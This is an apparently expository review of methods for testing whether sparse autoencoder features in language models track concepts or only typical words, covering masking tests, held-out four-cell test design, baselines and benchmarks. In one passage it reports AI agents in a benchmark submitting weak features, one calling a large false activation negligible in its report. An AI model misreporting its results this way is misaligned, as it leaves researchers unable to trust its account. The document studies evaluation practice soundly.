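They converted each measure to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting and took the highest of the four as the feature's score. A score of 0.90 means that the feature ranked above 90 percent of the others on at least one measure, not that it has a 90 percent chance of being an artifact.

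The researchers rejected features with scores above 0.80. Because the score is the maximum of four percentiles, many features will exceed this threshold however weak the artifacts are. If the four measures were independent, the expected share would be

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

The adapted method did far worse than that. Its classifiers used 711 features, and 679 of them (95.5 percent) exceeded the threshold in every setting where a classifier used them. Counting each use of a feature separately, the share was 98.9 percent. At most 80 percent of all features could exceed the threshold in a given setting, and only if no two of the four measures flagged the same feature.

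This result is harder to interpret because the adapted method's features fired much more often than the others. In the comparison of interventions described below, their median firing rate was 58 percent, compared with about 0.13 percent for randomly chosen active features. A feature that rarely fires can't score high on the letter or template measure, since it doesn't fire on most questions, whatever their letter or template. The artifact score may therefore partly measure how often a feature fires.

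Second, the adaptation probably favored formatting features. In multiple-choice questions, $u_{wrong}$ and $u_{correct}$ are vectors for letters such as "B" and "C," so the method selects features that push toward particular letters. Chen and colleagues tested their original method on datasets such as TriviaQA, where the answers are names and other words. The 95.5 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many of their original features have the same problem.

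### Predicting an error without tracking its cause

The adapted classifier still predicted errors, with an average test AUROC of 0.775, but classifiers trained on sets of 100 random active features reached 0.761. Many features therefore contained information about likely errors, and choosing features that push toward the wrong answer helped only a little.

A made-up example shows how a feature for an answer letter can predict errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and chooses A too often:

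| Model's choice | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| Another letter | 40 | 10 |

A feature that fires whenever the model chooses A fires on 30 of the 40 wrong answers and 20 of the 60 right ones. Its AUROC for errors is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{30}{40} - \tfrac{20}{60}\right) \approx 0.71$$

The feature predicts errors without responding to anything that makes an answer wrong. A random split of the questions won't reveal this, but reordering the options so that A is always correct will. The feature then fires on every right answer and no wrong one, so its AUROC for errors falls to zero.

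Nourbakhsh and colleagues also changed the features' activations and measured the effect on the model's answers. Features from the adapted method shifted the margin between the correct answer's score and the strongest wrong answer's by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for random features. But in 3,650 interventions, they turned only five wrong answers into right ones and nine right answers into wrong ones. A feature that pushes the model toward a certain letter could have this effect, because it helps when that letter is correct and does harm when it isn't.

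Features that passed the artifact filter were slightly more useful. Changing them in the text of the questions and options corrected 0.189 percent of wrong answers, compared with 0.058 percent for random features. However, the direction of their effect varied with the template and answer order. The researchers conclude that these features reflect competition between answers in particular contexts rather than a general mechanism that produces errors.

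Conversely, a feature can track a concept better than its score suggests because the labels are wrong. One task that Kantamneni and colleagues studied was identifying grammatical sentences in a standard dataset. The best feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but its AUROC was only 0.76. It also fired on some sentences labeled grammatical, and many of these were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25 percent of them.

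On sentences whose labels the three models rejected, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which in turn was more accurate than a dense probe. This supports the view that the feature tracks grammar, but the comparison favors any classifier that often disagrees with the labels. Even a coin flip would get half of these sentences right, whereas a classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels would get them all wrong. Across all sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate, so the single feature must have done worse where the labels were correct. A fairer test would have native speakers judge a random sample of sentences without seeing the labels or the feature's activations.

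## What remains when the telling words are removed

Question marks, full stops and answer letters all gave features misleading scores in the tasks above. But even when certain words accompany a concept throughout a test set, a feature that scores well may not depend on them. Researchers can check by deleting or replacing the words and measuring how much of the score remains. This is the reverse of inserting a feature's strongest words into unrelated text.

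### Stories that word counts can sort

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran such a test, though on averaged concept vectors and not on SAE features. They started from 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it. For each pair, two language models wrote 2,000 short stories in five languages, half for each side. The stories came in matched twos that shared a setup and characters and differed in which side they showed. The researchers ran them through a model, averaged the activations over each story's tokens (leaving out the first 50), and subtracted one side's mean from the other's:

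$$v = \mu_{concept} - \mu_{opposite}$$

The vector $v$ is a direction in the model's full activation space. No sparse dictionary is involved.

Even with matched setups, the two sides of a pair differed in vocabulary. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. To test how well words alone could separate the two sides, the researchers built a second classifier from counts of single words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those found in most stories. On held-out English stories, this classifier had a median AUROC of 0.986 across the 1,036 pairs and scored above 0.90 on 92 percent of them. Removing 107 common function words, such as "the" and "to," lowered the median only to 0.984. The classifier did worst on pairs whose two sides use similar language, such as egoism and altruism (0.719).

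The concept vectors scored about as well as a word counter. With 128 stories per side, their median AUROC on held-out stories was between 0.985 and 0.997, depending on the model. A high score on these stories therefore can't distinguish a concept vector from a word counter. Leaving out a whole language is a harder test. Vectors made from four languages separated stories in the fifth with a median AUROC of at least 0.997. A count of English words could not do this for Mandarin, but a direction for "sorry" and its translations might.

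A small set of examples can produce a vector that classifies well but points in a rather different direction from the one a larger set would give. In the same data, vectors made from eight stories per side reached a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors made from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. If the two sets differ only by random noise, more than half of each vector's squared length comes from the particular stories in its set.

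### Replacing sixty words

For the masking test, Scherbakov and colleagues chose ten pairs that ranged from easy to hard for the word counter. In each pair, they replaced every occurrence of each side's 30 most distinctive words with a generic noun such as "thing," "place" or "matter." As a control, they replaced 60 other words, chosen at random from words that appeared in at least five stories. They then recomputed each vector from the altered English stories and compared it with the original.

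The table gives the results for layer 21 of Qwen3-8B. The last column is the squared cosine after masking the distinctive words, which is the share of the original vector's squared length that lies along the new vector.

| Concept | AUROC of word counts | Cosine, distinctive words masked | Cosine, other words masked | Share of original direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 92% |
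| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Utilitarian push | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 61% |
| Universalism | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 96% |
| Excessive validation | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Self-care | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 92% |
| Legalism | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 88% |
| AI as co-author | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 90% |

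Eight of the ten vectors kept at least 88 percent of their original direction. How well words separated the stories poorly predicted how much a vector would change. Word counts sorted the "AI as co-author" stories perfectly, yet that vector changed little, while "utilitarian push" had less distinctive vocabulary and changed the most. So even when vocabulary separates the stories in a test set, the direction may not depend on that vocabulary.

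The paper goes further and suggests that the vectors capture the underlying concepts rather than only their characteristic vocabulary. Masking 60 words is too weak a test for that. Suppose a direction is simply the sum of equal, unrelated contributions from $n$ words, and masking removes $m$ of them. The cosine between the old and new directions is then

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{n}}$$

With 500 words and 60 removed, the cosine is 0.94. A direction built only from vocabulary could therefore match most of the results in the table if it drew on enough words. Words actually contribute unequally, and the researchers removed the most distinctive ones, which would lower the cosine. But related words such as "sorry" and "apologize" probably contribute in similar directions, which would raise it.

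The paper doesn't report the word counter's AUROC on the masked stories, which would be the most useful addition. A drop to 0.5 with the vectors unchanged would strongly support the concept reading, but if the AUROC stayed at 0.95, masking had left plenty of telling vocabulary. The paper also doesn't report the vectors' lengths. Masking could halve the difference between the two sides without changing the vector's direction, and the cosine would still be 1.0.

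Replacing 60 random words as a control probably changes less of the text than replacing the 60 most distinctive words, because most words in a collection of texts are rare. Part of the small change in the vectors when the distinctive words are replaced may therefore come from the greater damage to the text rather than the loss of those particular words.

Other results in the paper suggest that vocabulary partly explains the vectors. When the two sides of a pair used similar words, the researchers needed more stories to get a stable direction. They also compared each token's position along a vector with how typical the nearby words were of either side. For the current word, the correlation fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the last. For the preceding words, it was 0.44 at layer 22. So in the middle of the model, a vector's value follows the preceding vocabulary and not just the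 current word. A true concept vector would do this too, since a concept and its typical words occur together.

The researchers also used the vectors to search 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web texts. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 highest-ranked texts and had a language model judge up to five marked passages in each. About half of the texts (49 to 54 percent) had at least one passage that clearly expressed the concept. That is respectable for rare concepts in ordinary text, but the researchers report no rate for randomly chosen texts. The passages were often close to telling words, such as apologies when the concept was "admitting error."

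These results are indirect evidence about a particular SAE feature. They suggest that a model's activations carry information about a concept beyond its few most distinctive words, but an SAE can divide that information among several features, one of which detects "sorry." Scherbakov and colleagues also computed a new vector from the masked text. An SAE feature's direction is fixed, so a researcher would instead check whether the existing feature still separates the masked stories.

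### Gender features and gendered words

A well-known experiment with SAE features gives the concept reading much less support. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for repairing a classifier that has learned the wrong cue. A person inspects the SAE features that influence the classifier, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and switches them off.

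Researchers tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, using a classifier trained to tell nurses from professors. Gender matched profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could learn gender instead, but the two were unrelated in the test data. Switching off the gender features made the classifier less biased, and the researchers presented this as evidence that SAEs have practical uses.

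*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method, because features that only detect words such as "she" and "his" would be enough to produce the same improvement. It shows this by deleting gender-related words from the biased training data and training a new classifier without an SAE.

In one version, the classifier used only the embedding layer, where a token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. It averaged these vectors over the whole biography, which preserved information about which words occurred but not their order. According to the post, this classifier was 92.7 percent accurate on the unbiased data, while one trained on unbiased data with the gendered words left in was 89 percent accurate. These figures come from a single training run and a different language model from the one in the original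 experiment, so the gap between them means little. But they show that a classifier can do the task well from word counts, and that removing a list of words is enough to remove the bias.

Marks accepts that deleting the words works well here. He says the task was easier than he had expected and that he is now less confident that SHIFT will work on more complicated cues. He still thinks the idea is sound, because SHIFT can remove a known cue when no labelled data isolate it. Deleting words requires no such data either, but it works only when a list of words can capture the cue. His example is a model that outputs what people already believe instead of its own conclusions, and no word list would separate those two kinds of output.

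The critique shows that word detectors would have been enough for SHIFT to succeed on this task, so its success is no evidence that the "gender" features track gender more broadly. They may or may not be word detectors. To find out, a researcher could delete the gendered words from the biographies and check how the features respond. A feature for gender, unlike one for pronouns, should still respond to "president of the sorority", or to "played in the women's league" with "women's" deleted if the text still names a team known to be female.

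### From a bridge's name to its picture

The clearest evidence for individual SAE features comes from Templeton and colleagues. To test specificity, they rated four features, which concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. The scale ran from 0, for a label irrelevant to the text, to 3, for a label that cleanly identifies the part of the text where the feature fires. The labels fitted weak activations less closely than strong ones. The bridge feature, for instance, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

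These ratings can't distinguish a feature that tracks a concept from one that tracks only its name. If a feature fired only on the words "Golden Gate Bridge," every text that activated it would mention the bridge and deserve a 3. The researchers therefore tried text without the English name. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the SAE.

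This rules out a feature that detects only the English words, but not one that detects the bridge's name in many languages, since an article's first sentence normally includes the name. Some features missed Serbian text in Cyrillic, so success in these languages also doesn't guarantee success in every language.

Images are a better test, because a picture of the bridge need not contain its name in any language. The feature also fired on such pictures, even though the researchers had trained the SAE only on activations from text. They show examples and don't count how many pictures fail to activate the feature, but even a few clear successes are hard to explain by vocabulary.

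The researchers also found a feature for addition in computer code that passed a test close to an ideal minimal pair. Two programs each define a function "foo" that adds and a function "goo" that multiplies. A third function, "bar," calls "foo" in one program and "goo" in the other. The feature fires on "bar" only in the program where "bar" adds. Both programs contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and neither sign appears in the definition of "bar." When the researchers raised the feature's value while the model processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2, its output described the function as adding and gave the answer 3.

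This evidence is weakest on sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to measure because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias. They call the Wikipedia sentences only a basic check. That check doesn't show whether the bridge feature would fire on "the long red bridge at the mouth of the bay." Templeton and colleagues also chose the four rated features for their simple interpretations, so the results don't show how many other features would do as well.

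### Minimal pairs written by hand

Researchers can also leave the telling words out from the start. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for SAE features that represent emotions and techniques of fiction in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They argue for hand-written examples because texts written by the model under study would reflect how that model represents the concept, and searches of a large corpus tend to return whatever most often appears with the concept.

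Their best-controlled set has 12 pairs each for defamiliarization, which describes familiar things as if they were strange, and deep point of view, which gives a character's thoughts without phrases such as "she felt." Both versions in a pair have the same content, and neither contains a word for an emotion. For "show, don't tell," they used 60 scenes and asked the model to write each one freely, without clichés, or by showing emotion through the body and the senses. The version without clichés is a useful contrast because a feature that responds to any instruction about style would also be active there.

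In a dictionary of 131,072 features, some could respond more strongly to one technique in all twelve pairs by chance, so a ranking based on these pairs needs further checks.

Presa and de Oliveira use three:

- They list the 25 output words that the feature's direction promotes most, a method known as the logit lens. This helps rule out features that ranked high because of a scene's setting.
- A language model rates from 1 to 10 how well those words fit the concept, which removes candidates with mixed or unrelated vocabulary.
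- They steer the model with the feature, and five language models classify the resulting text. This rules out features whose words look right but whose effect is different.

The output words exposed a problem with the researchers' hand-written scenes. The Llama feature that ranked highest for confusion promotes "street," "city" and "sidewalk," and the one for excitement promotes "festival," "concert" and "camping." There were only five scenes per emotion, so these features may have ranked first because of where the scenes took place.

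Steering then corrected some of the ratings:

| Llama feature | Words it promotes | Rating | Emotion in the steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25003 | "comedy," "comedian" | 10 | Embarrassment in 2 of 3 samples |
| 64849 | "beauty" | 10 | Awe instead of aesthetic appreciation |
| 115327 | "atmospheric," "feeling," "impact" | 7 | Awe in 3 of 3 samples |
| 120000 (random control) | not rated | not rated | Confusion in 6 of 7 samples |

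The random feature had made the text incoherent, and the judges called that confusion. Without this control, any feature that disrupts the model's writing could pass as a feature for confusion. The table also shows that a strict cutoff on the ratings would have rejected a feature that reliably produces awe.

None of the three checks measures whether a feature fires on new text that contains the concept but not its typical words. For emotions, the checks may favor features that track words, because the researchers looked for features that promote the name of the emotion. A feature that makes the model write "sad" and "sorrow" would pass all three. The checks therefore complement tests on held-out text but can't replace them.

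The evidence for "show, don't tell" is also mixed. The researchers report one feature in each model that moves the writing toward sensory detail. Their Gemma example supports this, describing clinking silverware and an untouched plate of pasta. Their Llama example is less convincing because the steered text still tells the reader the mood, with "a melancholy veil" and shadows of the characters' hearts that "weighed heavy."

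For defamiliarization, they found a Llama feature that produced the right technique in 7 of 10 samples. For deep point of view, they found none, and only the steering test showed that the candidates were wrong, because steering with them produced defamiliarization instead. They suggest that deep point of view depends on sentence structure and on the absence of certain verbs, so no single feature may represent it.

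## Building a held-out test for one candidate feature

Suppose a researcher has used canonical prompts to find a candidate feature for broken promises and wants to know whether it tracks the concept or only verbs of promising. The researcher needs new texts that contain both the concept and its typical words, only one of them, or neither. The researcher also needs to fix the definition of the concept, the texts and the threshold before seeing where the feature fires on those texts. Otherwise, the researcher could adjust any of the three until the feature passes.

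### The labelling rule and the word list

The researcher should define the concept before looking at any features. A rule for broken promises might require that someone committed to an action and then didn't do it. It should also settle borderline cases, such as a promise kept two days late, one that isn't due yet, and one that illness made impossible to keep. A researcher who decides these cases after seeing the activations will be tempted to count the late promise as broken if the feature fires on it and kept if it doesn't.

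Two people then label every text by this rule without seeing the activations. The researcher should report how many texts they disagree on and leave those texts out of the main result.

The researcher has to find a candidate before listing typical words, because the list should include the tokens that activate that candidate most strongly as well as the obvious verbs. The researcher finds these tokens in development text, the text used to choose and adjust the feature. The list should also include parts of words. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, had AI agents search an SAE for the feature that best represents a given concept. An agent running Claude Opus 5 found a candidate for "cat" with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats, but also 44.00 on "copycat killer" and 24.54 on "catalytic converter," phrases the agent had written as hard negatives. It rejected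 the feature.

### Four versions of each situation

The easiest way to fill all four cells is to write four versions of the same situation:

| | Verb of promising | No verb of promising |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken promise** | The roofer promised to finish by May. In August the rain still came in. | The roofer said it would be done by May. In August the rain still came in. |
| **No broken promise** | The roofer promised to finish by May. By then the house was dry. | The roofer started in April. By May the house was dry. |

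Changing the job, the people and the dates turns each situation into a template for more texts. All four versions share a topic and have similar lengths, so a feature for house repairs can't separate them. A feature for unfinished work could still separate them, because the rain comes in only in the texts in the top row. So the bottom right cell should also contain texts such as "Nobody had offered to mend the roof, and in August the rain still came in."

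The same people, or the same language model, should write all four versions. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the positive texts and the Gemma model under study write the ordinary negative ones. The positive texts matched the concept's genre (prose, code or math), while the negative ones covered all three. A feature could therefore score well by responding to GPT-4o-mini's style or, for a programming concept, to code in general.

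Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used matched versions of images. They changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, with an image editor while trying to keep the rest of the picture the same. They then checked whether the SAE features matched to that attribute switched on when the editor added it and off when the editor removed it. For one type of SAE, larger dictionaries generally agreed better with human labels on ordinary bird photos, but the response to the edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. A feature can therefore occur together with a label and still not respond when the labelled attribute changes. The equivalent check for the roofer texts is to count how often the feature switches on when only the outcome changes from kept to broken.

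### Splitting by template, keyword and source

The researcher needs separate development and test texts, and a random split would put nearly identical sentences in both. Three other splits make the test harder:

- Splitting by template keeps all versions of a situation on the same side, so a feature chosen on texts about roofers has to work on texts about loans or visits.
- Splitting by keyword puts "promise" and "swear" in the development texts and "pledge," "vow" and "give one's word" in the test texts. The test should also include new sentences with the old keywords. If the feature fires on kept promises with "promise" but not with "pledge," it probably detects particular words.
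- Splitting by source tests the feature on news reports, novels or forum posts after development on sentences written for the purpose.

Even a large test set covers only part of the possible text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point geometrically in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, where they treat a concept as a set of examples. A feature can separate the concept perfectly on the tested data while its activation region includes large areas with no test data. Each additional source of text covers some of those areas.

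### Freezing the measurement

Before running the test, the researcher should write down the candidate feature, the layer, the pooling rule, the threshold and the result that would count as a pass. Using the test texts to choose any of these would inflate the score.

The Portuguese task in *SAEScientist-Bench* shows how much the pooling rule can matter. Tan and colleagues tested each agent's feature on eight Portuguese texts and 12 control texts that the agents had never seen. One feature had an AUROC of 0.969 with the maximum activation and 1.000 with the average of the three highest activations. The difference comes from three of the 96 possible pairs of a Portuguese text and a control text. The likely cause was one Portuguese word in a control text, on which the feature's activation reached 5.56. Either rule is defensible only if it is chosen before seeing these scores.

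A word's position can also distort the measurement. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues studied SAE features for nouns, verbs and other word classes in Llama 3 8B (*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, 2026). In short template sentences, some features fired on whichever word came first, and when the researchers put another word at the start, the activations moved to that word. Someone building a test can avoid this by opening every text with the same neutral phrase and leaving that phrase out of the score.

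A written pass criterion helps prevent an overly favorable reading of the results. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that had activated more strongly on its own English control (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). In another task, an agent running GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that reached 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, and the agent treated this activation as negligible in its report. For broken promises, the criterion could require the feature to fire on at least 80 percent of the texts in each cell with the concept and on at most 10 percent in each cell without it.

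The researcher should use the test texts only once. If the candidate fails and the researcher uses those texts to choose another, they should test the new candidate on fresh texts.

### Two candidates that tie on canonical prompts

Suppose the researcher tests two candidates on 100 texts per cell. These invented numbers show how many texts each feature fires on:

| Texts | Candidate A | Candidate B |
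|---|---|---|
| Concept and word | 95 | 96 |
| Concept only | 88 | 14 |
| Word only | 9 | 83 |
| Neither | 2 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 91.5% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 43% |

A set of canonical prompts contains only texts from the top and bottom cells ("concept and word" and "neither"). On these texts, both candidates have an AUROC of exactly 0.965 if each is scored only as on or off. On all 400 texts, A's AUROC is 0.93 and B's is 0.56.

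The separate cells also show what each feature responds to. Adding the concept raises A's firing rate by 86 points, both with the word (from 9 to 95) and without it (from 2 to 88). Adding the word raises it by 7 points, whether or not the concept is present. For B, the concept adds 12 points on average and the word adds 81. A therefore largely tracks the concept, while B mainly detects verbs of promising.

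Reporting only sensitivity could hide the fact that a feature also fires on words outside the concept. Bondielli and colleagues selected a group of features for each word class and found that, for most classes, at least one feature in the group fired on 95 percent or more of the held-out words. They describe the groups as stable. But on the template sentences, where sensitivity averaged 94 percent, precision was only 19 percent because the groups also fired on many words from other classes.

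### Uncertainty over templates

Texts from the same template are not independent. Suppose the 100 "concept only" texts come from ten templates with ten texts each, and A misses every text from one template, two from another and none from the rest. That gives the 88 percent in the table. If all 100 texts were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

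The ten templates have firing rates of 100 percent (eight times), 80 percent and 0 percent. Their standard deviation is 31.6 points, so the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{31.6}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

The 100 texts give only about as much information about this rate as ten or eleven independent texts would. The estimate would improve with new templates, but hardly at all with more texts from the same ones.

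To get an interval, the researcher can repeatedly draw ten templates with repeats allowed, keeping each template's four cells together, and recompute the rates each time. In this example, 95 percent of the draws put A's rate between about 68 and 100 percent. Even the low end is far above B's 14 percent, so the researcher can be confident that A's rate is higher. A's average meets the 80 percent criterion, but its true rate could be below that.

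### Rare false positives

The table gives each cell equal weight, but the cells aren't equally common in ordinary text. Suppose one text in a thousand reports a broken promise, half of these without a verb of promising, and 2 percent of the other texts contain such a verb. In 100,000 texts, A would fire on about 92 of the 100 that report a broken promise, 180 that contain a verb of promising but report no broken promise, and 1,958 with neither. Its precision would be only 4 percent.

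Most of the false positives come from the "neither" cell, which seemed the easiest, where A fired on two texts out of 100. With only two errors, the estimated rate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 7 percent. This cell therefore needs far more text than the others, but that text is also the easiest to find because most of a corpus belongs there.

If there are no false positives in $n$ independent texts, the false positive rate is below about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 texts, that limit is about 0.1 percent. If a higher threshold brought A's false positive rate on the "neither" texts down to 0.1 percent without lowering its sensitivity, its precision would rise from 4 to about 25 percent, and kept promises would become the main source of false positives. The limit holds only for text like the 3,000 samples, so results from news reports would be weak evidence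 of the rate on forum posts.

### Baselines

A bag-of-words classifier, which sees only how often each word occurs, tests whether vocabulary is enough to solve the task. The researcher should train it on the development texts and test it on the same texts as the feature. Because the four cells are balanced, the classifier can't use verbs of promising to separate the two groups. If it still reaches an AUROC of 0.8, other words, such as "still" or "never," distinguish the groups, and the researcher should rewrite the texts.

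Wu and colleagues used this baseline in *AxBench*. These are average AUROCs over sets of 500 concepts for two layers in each of two models:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that best separated the training texts | 0.917 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 |

Choosing the feature using training texts rather than its label made a large difference. But the chosen features beat word counts by only 0.003, so their score isn't evidence that they track more than vocabulary. One reason is that the concepts came from SAE labels, which Wu and colleagues point out often describe single tokens rather than abstract ideas.

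When a feature fails the test, the dense probe suggested earlier as a control for the reasoning features shows whether the activations contain information about the concept. At each token, a ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in the activation space, and a dense probe can learn any such boundary. If the probe fails too, the labels may be poor, the layer may be wrong, or the concept may not correspond to a single direction.

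Zhang and colleagues give the exact condition under which one ReLU feature could separate a concept $C$ from all other data $D$:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

Here $\mathrm{Conv}$ is the set of all weighted averages of the points, and the bar adds the boundary of that set. The condition fails if, for example, the other data surround the concept's data. No linear probe could then separate the two perfectly, so it would be unfair to blame the SAE when a single feature also fails to.

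A randomised SAE shows how much of a score comes from searching a large dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, the directions that determine when features fire stayed random, and the SAE learned only the thresholds and the decoder. In the other two, the decoder's directions stayed random or close to random, but the encoder could still learn when each feature should fire.

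For each concept, Korznikov and colleagues chose the feature with the largest difference of means and used it alone to classify texts. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with one type of SAE, the average accuracy was 72 percent for the trained SAE, 69 percent for the best version with a random decoder and 64 percent for the one with a random encoder, where chance was 50 percent. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is too strong, since the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 such comparisons. But even features with random encoder directions achieved about three fifths of the trained SAE's margin over chance.

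To use this baseline, the researcher runs the same search on the randomised SAE and gives its best feature the same four-cell test. If that feature does as well as candidate A, A's score isn't evidence that SAE training discovered the concept. A may still track the concept, though, because even a direction found by luck can do so on new text.

Control tasks test whether the search or classifier can fit arbitrary lists of words. Bondielli and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features to predict word classes, then retrained it after assigning each word a random class. Accuracy was 88 percent with the real classes and 54 percent with the random ones. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

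Another of their baselines, a classifier on the embedding layer, also reached 88 percent, which weakens this conclusion. At that layer, a word's vector doesn't depend on its context. Most words usually belong to one class, and words of the same class may have similar vectors, so a classifier can do well from word identity without memorizing arbitrary pairings. The control task rules out pure memorization, but the classifier may still rely on word identity.

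For broken promises, the researcher could randomly divide 20 unrelated verbs into two groups, label each text by its verb's group, and search for the feature that best separates the labels. Repeating this many times would show how high a score the search can reach when the labels depend only on which verb each text contains.

### How existing benchmarks choose their texts

None of four existing benchmarks fills and reports all four cells:

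| Benchmark | Positive examples | Negative examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues | Generated texts that include the concept | Unrelated texts and a few hard negatives with other word senses | Typical words in their usual sense without the concept; the concept without its typical words |
| SAEBench's sparse probing | Texts with a certain label, such as a profession or news topic | Texts without that label | Control of vocabulary |
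| *SAEScientist-Bench*, by Tan and colleagues | Texts that express the concept | Confusable and unrelated texts | Separate scores for the two kinds of negatives; positives without typical words |
| Concept annotations, by Klotz and colleagues | Images with a labelled attribute | Images without it, and edited pairs | Text and its vocabulary |

*AxBench* builds its hard negatives by listing phrases related to a concept, picking those with several meanings, and generating texts that use one of the other meanings. Like the sense tests described earlier, this method leaves out texts about kept promises.

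These hard negatives are also scarce. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used ten *AxBench* concepts, each with 36 positive texts, 36 random negatives and between two and eight hard negatives. Overall, hard negatives made up only 12 percent of the negative texts. A detector that ranked every hard negative above every positive text could still have an AUROC of about 0.88.

One method, an "activation oracle," is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its AUROC fell from 0.877 on all negatives to 0.756 on hard negatives alone. The SAE's AUROC fell only from 0.704 to 0.693, so hard negatives explain little of its poor result.

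Korznikov and colleagues used the sparse probing task from SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests, for their comparison. The task covers professions, product categories and sentiment, human languages, programming languages, and news topics. Words alone are often enough to identify these. The task is useful for comparing SAEs, but a high score doesn't show that a feature tracks a topic apart from its vocabulary.

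*SAEScientist-Bench* comes closest to the procedure described here, because agents choose features using their own texts and the benchmark tests those features on different texts. For the Portuguese task, the features chosen by three agents didn't fire on a held-out Portuguese passage about rain but did fire on an English warranty statement. However, the benchmark combines confusable and unrelated texts in one AUROC, so good results on the unrelated texts can hide poor results on the confusable ones. Its small test sets also make the scores very uncertain.

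### Whether the feature produces the concept

Candidate A could pass every test so far without having much effect on what the model writes. Steering and ablation (switching the feature off) test that effect, and their results belong in a separate part of the report. In *AxBench*, the features that best separated the training texts were much better detectors than those chosen by label, but scored slightly lower on steering (0.157 versus 0.165, on a scale from 0 to 2).

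Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. Both of their scores start with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear among these 20. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measure the change in

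$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the rank of the likeliest of the 20 tokens among the model's predictions, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones. One early feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school," as though the previous word had been "primary." Steering with a late feature that had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

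Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores makes steering on *AxBench* two to three times better than in the results Wu and colleagues had published. But Arad and colleagues' scores were already higher than those before filtering. The strictest filter raised their average from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The filter also removes concepts whose features fail it, so the remaining concepts may be easier. The output score still looks useful for choosing a feature to steer with, but the size of the gain is less certain.

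Neither score can replace the four cells. A detector for the word "promise" whose direction also promotes "promise" would have a high input score and could have a high output score too. To test whether candidate A makes the model write about broken promises, the researcher could steer the model with it and have people sort the resulting stories into the same four cells. If stories about kept promises become as common as stories about broken ones, the feature makes the model write about promises in general.

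To test the effect of ablating candidate A, the researcher could add a question such as "Did the roofer do what he said he would?" after each test text and compare the model's answers with A on and off. Switching off random features with similar activation would show how much of any change comes from simply disturbing the model. If the answers stay the same, A may still track broken promises, because other features could carry the same information.
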